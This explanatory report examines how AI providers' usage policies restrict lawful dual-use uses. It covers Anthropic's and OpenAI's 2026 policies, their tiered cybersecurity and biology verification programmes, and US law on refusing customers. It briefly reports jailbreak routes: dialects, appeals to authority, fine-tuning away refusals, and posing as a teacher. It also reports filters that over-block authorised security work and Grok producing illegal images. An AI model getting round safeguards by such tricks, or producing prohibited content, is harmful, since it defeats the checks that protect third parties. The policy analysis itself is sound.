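# Usage policies and legal prohibition: whether AI providers should restrict dual-use capabilities that the law leaves open

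## What usage policies forbid that the law allows

Companies that sell access to AI models publish rules on what customers may do with them, and some of those rules forbid things that the law permits. The *Usage Policy* of the American company Anthropic, for example, prohibits using its products to design or develop weapons. A firearms manufacturer therefore may not use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to design a rifle, even if it holds every licence its government requires. The manufacturer accepts this restriction as a condition of getting access.

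Much of the argument about usage policies that forbid what the law allows concerns dual-use technology, which serves legitimate purposes but can also cause serious harm. Tools that find flaws in software are a common example. A program's owner needs them to repair the flaws, but an intruder can use the same findings to break in. AI models provide dual-use help on request in many fields.

A provider is a company that offers access to an AI model it runs or licenses. Its usage policy is its published set of rules on what its products may be used for, which bind users by contract. A legal prohibition is a state-enforced ban in legislation, a regulation or a court order. Provider discretion is a provider's freedom to decide which lawful uses and users to refuse. The law and the provider can each allow or forbid a use, so there are four combinations.

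| | Provider allows it | Provider denies it |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawful** | A tenant asks what the eviction statute says | A licensed arms maker asks for help designing a rifle |
| **Unlawful** | Users of the chatbot Grok make sexualised images of real women and children | A criminal asks for ransomware to extort a hospital |

The dispute concerns the top right cell, the lawful but denied uses, which a provider's rules or safeguards block. The bottom left cell, unlawful uses that a provider allows, is nearly empty on paper. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) examined the policies of 30 AI developers and found that all 30 banned content that violates the law. Unlawful uses get through when enforcement fails. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) reports that in under three weeks xAI's Grok generated at least 20,000 images of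 a kind the European Commission had declared illegal, although xAI had said it would suspend users who made them.

### The current rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both replaced their usage policies in November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), effective 12 November, contains prohibitions that apply to everyone, requirements for high-risk uses, and guidelines for particular products such as chatbots and services for minors. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, are shorter. They group the prohibitions under broad aims such as protecting people and respecting privacy, then add a section on training other models and a clause that lets OpenAI grant exceptions.

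Much of both policies repeats the law. Anthropic forbids users to traffic people, infringe intellectual property, break into computers, make child sexual abuse material or violate any other applicable law. OpenAI similarly bans fraud, illicit goods and breaches of other people's systems. Repeating the law still has an effect, because the provider can close an account on its own judgement, without a prosecution or trial.

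Whether a rule follows the law often depends on a single word. Anthropic's usage policy bans "illegally" acquiring, selling or transferring weapons, but it bans designing, producing, modifying or testing them whether or not the law allows it. The second ban also covers targeting software and mounting weapons on drones. OpenAI bars weapons "development, procurement, or use", which, read literally, would cover a licensed hunter asking which rifle to buy. Policy and law mostly agree on chemical and biological weapons, since treaties and national statutes already forbid making them.

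Anthropic and OpenAI have different rules on sexual content. Anthropic prohibits all explicit material, including fiction about consenting adults and what it calls "erotic chats". OpenAI prohibits sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and anything that sexualises people under 18, but has no general ban on explicit material for adults. Both are American companies selling into largely the same markets, so the law can't explain the difference.

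Usage policies also go further than the law in police work. Anthropic forbids using its models to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest, charge or sentence. It also forbids using them to track people without their consent, and its list of prohibited uses names facial recognition, predictive policing and monitoring in law enforcement investigations. A detective with a warrant could lawfully do some of this. Police and courts may still use the models for legal research.

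OpenAI instead requires its review and approval for law enforcement use. It also bans a few practices, including real-time biometric identification in public spaces and predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime. Several of these bans closely resemble prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act, so they may largely repeat the law for a customer in France, but they go beyond it for a customer in much of the United States.

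Both companies also restrict the use of their models' outputs to train other models. Anthropic requires prior authorisation for training any AI model this way. OpenAI's ban applies only to models intended as alternatives to or substitutes for its own, but it also covers help such as writing training tasks, scoring or ranking answers, and filtering data, even by someone who never trains the resulting model. OpenAI says the rule is for safety, because training on outputs can transfer capabilities without their safeguards. The rule also protects OpenAI from competitors, and safety does not explain why it covers only substitutes for OpenAI's products and leaves out dangerous models that do not compete with them.

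Other rules cover conduct that has little to do with dual-use harm. OpenAI bars real-money gambling, political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic has just dropped a ban on individually targeted campaigning, and it now bars "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models.

A third group of rules permits a use on conditions. Anthropic lists eleven areas, including medicine, credit, housing and employment, in which a qualified person must review the model's recommendation before anyone relies or acts on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. Some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim, need no such review. When Claude controls machinery that could injure someone and no human approves each step, a qualified person must be able to watch and stop the machinery, and the limits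 on speed, force or dose must work independently of the model. OpenAI likewise forbids automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. A lender can meet such a condition by hiring a reviewer, but no similar step would bring the arms maker's use within Anthropic's general policy.

### Restrictions by use, by user and by capability

The rifle ban restricts a use of Claude without excluding arms makers as customers. An arms maker can still have Claude draft a payroll system or translate a safety manual, and Anthropic states that its rules "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry". In practice, though, a weapons ban affects weapons companies far more than other businesses.

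Some policies restrict who may use a model. OpenAI requires prior approval for any business that runs a platform giving third parties direct access to its models, whatever those third parties want to do. Anthropic excludes customers outside its list of supported regions. Klyman noted that Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, restricted firms with more than 100 million users from using one of its models. Exceptions can also depend on the user. OpenAI may lift some prohibitions for a specific partner after reviewing the partner and its commitments, the proposed use and the safeguards, and Anthropic may agree on tailored terms with certain government customers.

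OpenAI once required developers to register their applications and wait for approval, according to the changelog attached to its policies. It dropped the approval step in October 2022 and registration the following month, and began monitoring for violations instead. The November 2026 text sets approval requirements for intermediaries and for those with national security or law enforcement purposes. Customers who already hold express permissions keep them, according to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026).

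Restrictions by capability withhold a function regardless of the user's purpose. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) forbid using its image features to help identify a person, and this applies to a museum curator trying to identify someone in an old photograph as much as to a stalker. The same terms bar users of the company's healthcare product from analysing medical images with it. Under such rules, the provider does not have to judge motives, which customers can lie about, but honest customers who need the function cannot use it.

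### The contract and the safeguards

A usage policy binds users by contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are a contract that incorporates its usage policy, so a user who breaks a rule in the policy breaks the contract. Safeguards, by contrast, are technical measures, such as trained refusals and real-time filters, that stop a model from giving certain help. Klyman separates acceptable use policies, which govern what users do, from model behaviour policies, which govern what the model does. Developers often base their model behaviour policies on their acceptable use policies. OpenAI, for instance, removed some erotic material from the training data of its earlier model GPT-4 because it conflicted with the usage policy, and trained the model to refuse certain requests.

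Until November, Anthropic's usage policy allowed the company to block outputs when a user's inputs violated the policy. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the old and new texts and found that Anthropic had separated blocking from violations. The company now writes that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation".

A bank may hire a security tester to look for weaknesses in its own network. Anthropic's policy expressly permits this work because the bank has authorised it. A filter may still block the tester, however, because the request can read exactly like an intruder's. The tester then goes without the help despite having broken neither the law nor the contract, unless Anthropic grants adjusted safeguards through a verification programme, in which users prove who they are and what they do. Disguising the request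 to get past the filter would itself be a breach, since Anthropic forbids bypassing its guardrails without authorisation.

Filters also miss some prohibited content. Klyman cites research in which unusual dialects or appeals to authority got models to produce it, and other work in which customers removed a model's trained refusals by training it further through the provider's own interface. So a list of prohibited uses is a poor guide to what a model will refuse.

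Anthropic could previously act against an account if it learned of a violation, but the new policy, as Rijo points out, also allows it to act if it suspects one. The policy adds warnings and limits as milder responses alongside suspension and termination. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the revisions as clarifications of existing rules, which may well be right for the prohibitions. The move from knowledge to suspicion looks more substantial, because a customer who has done nothing wrong can now lose access under the policy.

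Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters without the developer's permission, so the contract is almost the only way to restrict its use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares the restrictions attached to five such model families and records that the licence of the Chinese developer DeepSeek rules out military use. A developer has few ways of finding out how people use a model on their own computers. Klyman adds that it is unclear whether copyright, on which these licences rest, covers models at all. An arms company with a legal department would probably obey DeepSeek's licence, but an anonymous individual has little reason to.

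### The 2024 survey and what has changed since

Klyman's survey shows how much providers already differed in April 2024. It identified 127 distinct prohibited uses across the 30 policies and recorded which developers named each one. Anthropic named 69, OpenAI 46 and the Technology Innovation Institute, in the United Arab Emirates, 6. Just over 40 of the 127 concerned potentially illegal content, so a large share of the list covered uses that the law does not generally forbid. Only 7 developers named weapons, while 22 barred customers from training other models on their outputs or from building a competing service.

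These counts record what a policy mentions, not how strict it is. Klyman notes that more policies named misinformation (26) than child sexual abuse material (21), and takes this as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. That may be so, but every policy had a general ban on illegal content, which already covered child sexual abuse material. Misinformation is often lawful, so a developer that wanted to prohibit it had to name it.

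Klyman reported in an earlier post on the same work, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, that only 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies and only 2 gave users any justification when they enforced them. Those figures come from a 2023 transparency index, not from the 30 policies. By May 2024, 10 of 14 developers disclosed at least some high-level details about enforcement, 8 disclosed whether users could appeal, and Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

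Providers' terms have continued to differ. Davidson and colleagues compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All five prohibited illegal activities. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had terms on developing weapons or on surveillance and criminal justice, and only Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google had terms against sexually explicit content. An arms maker that Anthropic turned away could therefore have found large providers whose terms had no specific rule against its work.

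Outsiders can read what a provider forbids, but they have little evidence of how often it turns away lawful customers. OpenAI now tells users in its policy that they can appeal. Across the industry, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that the average transparency score had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Some of the fall may be due to new companies and changes to many of the indicators, although most of the companies scored in both years also lost points. How people use the models after release was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

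## How providers decide which users get restricted capabilities

Providers have begun to ask who is making a request and whose systems it concerns, because a bank's security tester and an intruder may word their requests identically. OpenAI and Anthropic both run verification programmes for cybersecurity and biology, so the same question can now get a full answer, a weaker one or a refusal, depending on the account that sends it.

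### From chosen partners to open applications

Providers made exceptions for particular customers before they had formal programmes. In an earlier report on its safeguards, Anthropic wrote that its filters did not restrict model output for some users. Its staff vetted these users by hand, checking whether each user's organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and kept its information secure.

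The cybersecurity programmes began in 2026, when OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February. In April, Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos, from general release and gave a preview to selected partners, including those in a scheme called Project Glasswing. According to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*, the partners included Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) puts the number of organisations at about 150.

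Other security workers could apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which opened in mid-April according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). The newsletter's author was blocked one morning and approved by the afternoon. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes an early version of the programme, which was free and covered only the company's Opus and Sonnet models, which are less capable than Mythos.

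In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards for general use, and let the Glasswing partners upgrade to Mythos 5. It suspended both models that month after a US government order and later restored them. In October it divided the Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and made Mythos models available in each. Within about six months, access to Mythos had widened from some 150 chosen organisations to individuals on a paid plan who do security work and pass the checks.

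### OpenAI's Daybreak

Trusted Access is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of cybersecurity products. The suite also includes a plugin for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, that scans code, prepares patches and supports authorised security assessments. For work outside the plugin, OpenAI has three levels of access. Accounts without approval get standard safeguards, which suit tasks such as reviewing and patching code. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware, responding to intrusions or sorting reported flaws by urgency. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments that the system's owner has authorised and for controlled research into vulnerabilities.

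Each level changes the safeguards on some models and leaves others alone.

| Model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models such as GPT-5.5 | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
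| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

Users who have passed every Blue check face the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as users who have passed none. OpenAI says it is working to bring reduced refusals on the earlier GPT-6 Astra to Blue users, and suggests they use GPT-6 Sol or Luna in the meantime.

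An individual applying for Blue must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and turn on Advanced Account Security. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is present at sign-in. The key's secret must be impossible to copy to another device, so a passkey saved on a phone does not count. The applicant can start identity verification only after meeting these requirements, and a review follows. These demands make sense because a thief who took over the account would get the same reduced refusals as its owner.

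Organisations have a different application process. An administrator must submit the application, which may have to describe the organisation, its security capabilities and the defensive work it wants to do. Governments have their own form. Daybreak is not available in every region.

OpenAI says it considers four factors: identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It does not say how it weighs them. The last factor is about how useful an applicant would be to others, which has little to do with how dangerous the applicant is. It could favour the maintainer of a widely used program over a shopkeeper who wants to test one website, even if neither poses much risk.

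Individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red, although OpenAI says some may have access as an exception. A contract or purchase alone does not guarantee a company access to Daybreak.

Approved users still face several limits. The reduced refusals are off by default, so an administrator must enable them for particular staff or projects, and they apply only to requests for which Daybreak is on. Users may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell the access or build it into a product for customers. OpenAI's systems can still block a request or send it to another model, and the model can decline, particularly when a request looks offensive or is too ambiguous. An organisation using GPT-6 Cyber must also connect from approved internet addresses.

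### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) bases its tiers on kinds of work. The main dividing line is penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break into a system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and other offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
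| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic includes its strongest cyber models in every tier and varies what they will do by tier. A bug bounty hunter, who looks for flaws in companies' software for a reward, can therefore use Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards set for defensive work. Some activities are off limits in all three tiers, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data.

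For Defense Access, individuals verify their identity with a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, while organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants also describe their security work, and organisations attest to basic account security. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant sign-in methods and will no longer accept long-lived access keys for software.

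Red Team Access also requires evidence of competence and standing. A testing firm can qualify with one strong proof in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm with none of the listed proofs needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A company's own team must name its leader, show that the company has a security programme, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. All applicants at this level must also attest to controls such as background checks and company-controlled devices, and a complete application does not guarantee approval.

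For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each application "in collaboration with the US government", and applicants must list what they cannot do under Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, because most operators need only defensive help. Members of Project Glasswing move into this tier without a new approval for current models.

An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons why an organisation might not get access. Anthropic considers what the organisation does and whether this can be confirmed. It also considers the organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because the capabilities might be passed on or put to other uses.

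These last two reasons concern more than the applicant's own conduct. A firm with a clean record could be rejected because of the country it works in or because most of its clients are police forces, and better paperwork would not help. The caution is understandable, since diversion is a real risk with software that is easy to copy, but it restricts lawful businesses in a way that no legislature has chosen.

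Approval normally covers security work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. Each service it provides to clients needs a further approval. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, the organisation's staff operate the model and the client sees only finished work that those staff have reviewed. Anthropic is also taking applications for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but not for products that let customers write their own prompts.

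By default, members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. The main exception is for organisations that already have an exemption. Identity checks show who holds an account, and monitoring lets Anthropic find out whether an approved user has started using it for something else.

### Fable, Mythos and the biology programmes

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model at the same price, but with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone, while users must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic therefore does not have to train a weaker model for the public.

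Some flagged requests to Fable go to another model instead of being refused. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications automatically send flagged cybersecurity questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Claude Opus 5. Developers who use Anthropic's API must set up this fallback themselves.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the previous version, describes safeguards that let the model look for vulnerabilities in software but not develop exploits for them. Requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and scans of compiled programs were redirected to Opus models. This line is sensible because finding a flaw is the step a defender needs most, whereas an attacker also needs a working exploit. But it is rough, because defenders write exploits too, often to prove that a flaw matters.

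Outside the restricted fields, the two models perform similarly. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. These scores are weak evidence of how the models compare in professional biology, where the safeguards intervene much more often.

In August, Anthropic said in *Expanding support for scientists* that biology and chemistry researchers would be limited to Opus models for now, because Fable blocked professional biology and drug development queries. Anthropic was then enrolling the first participants in what became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Members use Mythos with safeguards set for professional research and development, and all other safeguards stay on. Life sciences researchers can now apply. Approval for cybersecurity does not carry over, so a hospital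 wanting help with both network defence and drug research would need approval under both programmes.

OpenAI's biology programme, as the company described it in June 2026, was narrower. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* was for select institutions that had service agreements with OpenAI, so an independent biologist without one could not join. Institutions had to ask their account representative for an application, and OpenAI assessed their biosafety and security controls and the intended use. Approved institutions got more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocked help with weapons. The company acknowledged that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

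### The same request from three users

Suppose a shipping company gives a tester written permission to attack its network. The tester asks an AI model to look for weak points and then write an exploit proving that one of them lets an intruder in. The request is lawful no matter who makes it, as long as the tester stays within the permission.

An unverified user with an ordinary account would get the least access. OpenAI's standard safeguards allow threat modelling and code review but would probably block the exploit. Fable 5.2 would probably pass the work to Opus 4.8, which has its own cybersecurity safeguards. The written permission makes no difference because neither system can verify it.

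A verified freelancer can get more help with parts of the job. With Daybreak Blue, GPT-6 Sol refuses fewer of the freelancer's requests and can sort and assess the flaws that turn up. A full attack on the network fits OpenAI's description of Red, but individuals cannot apply for Red. The newest models also keep their standard safeguards.

At Anthropic, the freelancer can hold Defense Access and use Mythos 5.2 to confirm that a flaw is real, but penetration testing requires Red Team Access. The job also doesn't count as the independent bug bounty research that Defense Access covers for individuals, because the shipping company is a client. The freelancer would do better to register a business and apply as a firm. A one-person firm could not show two certified testers, but a recent CVE credit in the firm's name might be enough.

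An approved security firm can do most of the job with either provider. Under Daybreak Red, OpenAI's newest general models refuse fewer of the firm's requests, and the firm also gets access to GPT-5.6 Cyber. The rules allow it to test the shipping company's network with the company's explicit permission. But OpenAI limits Daybreak to internal use and excludes "customer-facing workflows", so a careful firm would ask how much client work its approval covers. With Anthropic's Red Team Access, the firm can have Mythos write the exploit once it has also registered its testing as a managed service. Anthropic aims to decide on such services in about a week.

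A freelancer and a firm may have the same skill and the same permission from the same client. They differ mostly in how much evidence they have that a provider can check from a distance, such as registrations, accreditations and published work. A criminal would find this evidence harder to fake than a statement of good intentions, and a firm has a reputation to lose. But established businesses are more likely to have such evidence than newcomers.

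### What a rejected applicant can do

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises rejected applicants an individual explanation. OpenAI's system may offer another attempt to an individual who fails identity verification. If the account remains ineligible, support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks. Anthropic lets applicants try again after seven days and advises them to bring stronger evidence. Its list of general reasons for refusal can guide a new application, but it doesn't show applicants which reason applied to them. An organisation that asks for Red Team or Specialized Access but qualifies only for a lower tier gets the lower tier while the review continues.

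Both routes are new applications to the company that rejected the first one. They differ from the appeals mentioned in OpenAI's usage policy, which concern action against users who have broken its rules, whereas a rejected applicant may not have broken any.

Approved users have somewhat more recourse when a filter blocks work that their tier allows. Fintable (2026), an Anthropic customer, posted an email in which Anthropic's safeguards team points to a form for reporting such mistakes and says that staff will review the specific block. The team adds that some work, including ransomware development, stays blocked regardless of the customer's status. OpenAI asks users to send its support staff the error message and a short description of the task.

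Users can also lose access after approval. Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. At OpenAI, individuals can lose Daybreak Blue if they switch off the required account security, and switching it back on does not restore access. OpenAI also removed Blue from some individual accounts after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told those users to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access.

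## Whether the law lets a provider refuse a lawful customer

Private sellers in the United States, including AI providers, may generally choose their customers without giving a reason. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, assume that OpenAI could refuse to let anyone use ChatGPT. A rejected customer can force a sale only under a specific law that overrides the seller's choice. Several such laws exist, but hardly any of them depend on whether the customer's intended use was lawful.

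### Discrimination and nationality

Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion or national origin in places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres, so it doesn't easily apply to software sold online. An older federal statute, Section 1981, gives people of every race the same right to make contracts, including contracts for software. The customer must show that the seller would have made the contract but for the customer's race. The statute doesn't cover discrimination based on national origin alone, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether it stops private companies from discriminating against non-citizens.

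California's Unruh Civil Rights Act goes further. It applies to businesses of every kind, including online ones, and protects traits including national origin, citizenship and immigration status. If a provider rejected a San Francisco security researcher from a verification programme only because she held an Iranian passport, she would have a serious claim, worth at least $4,000 per violation, unless federal law required the refusal. But she would usually have to prove intentional discrimination, not just that an identity check rejects more foreign passports than American ones.

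Anthropic's list of supported regions restricts customers by location, which is not one of the traits listed in California's Unruh Civil Rights Act. An arms maker has an even weaker case, because the listed traits are personal and making arms is a trade. In 2019 the California Supreme Court heard a similar case against the payments company Square, whose terms barred bankruptcy lawyers. One of them had sued without ever signing up. The court held that people in his position could sue, but it did not decide whether the Act protects an occupation at all.

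### Competition and common carriage

Antitrust law also generally lets sellers choose their customers. In 1919, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Colgate* that a manufacturer may decide whom to deal with if it does not intend to create or maintain a monopoly. A rejected customer would therefore have to show that the provider has monopoly power in some market and that the refusal helped it gain or keep that power. In the best-known successful case, the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains stopped selling a joint ticket with the fourth, giving up revenue to hurt its rival. The Supreme Court has since described that case as near the outer limit of liability.

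An arms maker does not compete with Anthropic and can buy from other providers, so it would probably fail on both points. Some plaintiffs argue instead that a service is an "essential facility" that its owner must share. Henderson and Lemley think this is very hard to prove. They cite the data company hiQ, which lost its antitrust arguments against LinkedIn in a district court even though it relied on LinkedIn's public profiles.

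Courts are more suspicious of a seller that will deal only with customers who promise not to compete. Bans on using a model's outputs to train rival models are therefore the rules most exposed to antitrust law. Agreements between providers are risky too. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers whose members jointly refused to supply shops that sold copied designs, even though the guild's aim was to stop copying. Each provider can decide alone to refuse penetration testers, but if several agreed on a shared blacklist, a court could treat it as a boycott.

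Common carriers, such as railways and telephone companies, must serve all paying customers on reasonable terms. To decide whether a business is a common carrier, courts usually ask whether it offers its service to the public indiscriminately or chooses its customers case by case. AI providers publish long lists of prohibited uses and vet applicants for their strongest tools, so they don't seem to be carriers under this test. The test is somewhat circular, since a company can escape the duty by announcing that it will be selective. A legislature could respond by imposing the duty by statute.

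Even a carrier could traditionally refuse dangerous goods. But in 1979 a federal appeals court held that railways could not reject radioactive materials as too dangerous when federal safety rules governed their transport. If AI providers were carriers, the same reasoning would let them refuse to offer a risky capability only until a regulator set safety standards for it.

### Promises in published policies

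A provider that publishes one policy and applies another faces more legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and antitrust agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices. To prove deception, it would have to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affected their choice. To prove unfairness, it would have to show that the practice caused substantial injury that customers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh.

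In February 2025 the FTC asked people whom technology platforms had banned or demoted to describe what had happened. It has since investigated YouTube. Insurance Journal's *FTC Probing YouTube Over Social Media Policies* (2026) reported in August, citing unnamed people, that the agency had nearly finished preparing for a possible lawsuit. Investigators were asking whether users had signed up believing they could post material that YouTube later removed. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, stated the principle publicly: "Whatever your policies are, you have to follow them." Such a case has little precedent, and some of the agency's career staff privately disagreed with bringing it.

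PEP (2025), a programme on economics and privacy at George Mason University, told the FTC that removing content could be deceptive if it directly contradicted a specific promise about moderation. PEP thought other cases were unlikely to qualify because most terms of service reserve broad discretion. FIRE, a free speech group, argues in *The FTC is overstepping its authority — and threatening free speech online* that the agency cannot get around the First Amendment by calling editorial decisions it dislikes unfair or deceptive. Reason, a libertarian magazine, adds that a platform would not break the law merely by discriminating against conservatives.

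AI providers' terms also give them broad discretion, including to withdraw an approved user's access, so withdrawal alone hardly breaks a promise. If a filter blocks a security tester's authorised work, the tester has a slightly better argument, because Anthropic's usage policy permits that work, but the policy also warns that such blocks may happen. An advertisement promising security testers full help would expose the company to more legal risk than the policy does.

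The FTC is also investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an agency spokesperson confirmed in October 2026 that it had issued subpoenas about possible consumer protection violations. Curi's (2026) *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reports that each company received 50 pages of demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in model design.

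The demands focus on safety incidents, so the more likely complaint is that the companies protected people less than they said they would, whereas the YouTube theory is that a company restricted people more than it said it would. An AI provider could face both complaints at once if its safeguards block permitted work and miss prohibited work. But neither complaint would entitle a customer to a capability, because a company can usually fix the mismatch between its policy and practice for the future by rewriting the policy.

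### Whether a duty to answer would compel speech

The First Amendment gives users no claim against a provider that refuses to serve them. As Tech Policy Press' *The Conservative Political Playbook Driving the FTC Platform Censorship Inquiry* explains, it restrains the government, not private platforms that suspend users. If a legislature ordered providers to serve every lawful use, a provider could invoke the First Amendment and argue that the state was forcing it to speak.

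The main authority is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had limited the power of large social media companies to remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a company makes expressive choices when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed, and that a state may not override those choices merely because it wants a better balance of views.

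A provider can argue that its First Amendment claim is stronger than a social media platform's because it trains its model to follow guidelines it wrote, and the words come from its own product instead of from users. The opposing argument is that nobody at the company chooses any particular answer. Justice Barrett raised a similar doubt in *Moody*, asking whether a person with First Amendment rights makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide what counts as hateful. Henderson and Lemley leave the question open but cite scholars who argue that developers' limited control over outputs weakens the claim to protection.

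In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, ruled in a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. She was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Anthropic has also relied on the First Amendment in its litigation with the US government over military uses.

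Much would depend on what a must-serve law required. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law that pressed universities to give military recruiters the same campus access as other employers, reasoning that it regulated what law schools did, not what they said. A duty to sell ordinary accounts to arms makers would resemble that law, while a duty to make a model write campaign speeches that its developer had trained it to refuse would be much closer to *Moody*. Exploit code falls between the two, because courts have treated computer code as speech but allow more regulation of what it does when run.

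### Suing a user and closing an account

Courts may not enforce every condition a provider attaches to access, even though the provider is free to refuse access. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argued in 2025 that many of AI companies' terms may be unenforceable. At the time, they knew of no model developer that had sought damages or a court order against a user for breaking its terms.

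The first question is whether a contract exists. US courts usually enforce terms that a user has clicked to accept, and usually don't enforce terms that are only available through a link on the site. Terms presented in a notice beside a sign-in button fall between these two cases. Anthropic makes users accept its terms when they create an account, so it has a contract with them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model from a third party's page may never have agreed to any terms.

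AI companies also probably don't hold copyright in the outputs and models they are trying to control. The US Copyright Office requires a human author, which excludes text generated entirely by a model. Henderson and Lemley think a model's parameters probably fail the same test, because an automated training process sets their values. A company without a copyright has to rely on its contract, but federal copyright law can override ("preempt") a contract claim that would recreate copyright protection.

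Federal appeals courts disagree about when copyright law preempts a contract claim. The Seventh Circuit held in 1996 that a contract differs from a copyright because it binds only those who agree to it. The Second Circuit, however, held that copyright law preempted a contract claim by the lyrics site Genius, which had sued Google for copying its transcriptions of lyrics that Genius did not own.

Bans on training rival models closely resemble the claim on which Genius lost. Rules against harmful uses have a better chance in court because they concern the purpose of the use more than the copying. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a disinformation campaign run through ChatGPT. OpenAI could argue that it objects to the deception and the damage to its business, not to the copying of text it doesn't own. Henderson and Lemley expect policy considerations to help the company, but don't consider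 the result certain.

Even a provider that won a breach-of-contract suit might achieve little. A contract binds only the parties to it, so someone who finds a model's output online can use it freely. The provider would also struggle to quantify its loss. The federal computer crime statute offers little help, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people who are allowed into a system do not break the statute merely by misusing it. A user who gets a model to write a password cracker by pretending to teach a security class breaks the provider's rules, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that this counts as hacking.

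Stolen access is different because the intruder has no permission to use the service at all. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that it accused of using stolen customer credentials to enter its hosted OpenAI service and produce harmful images. The company therefore did not have to rely on its rules about use.

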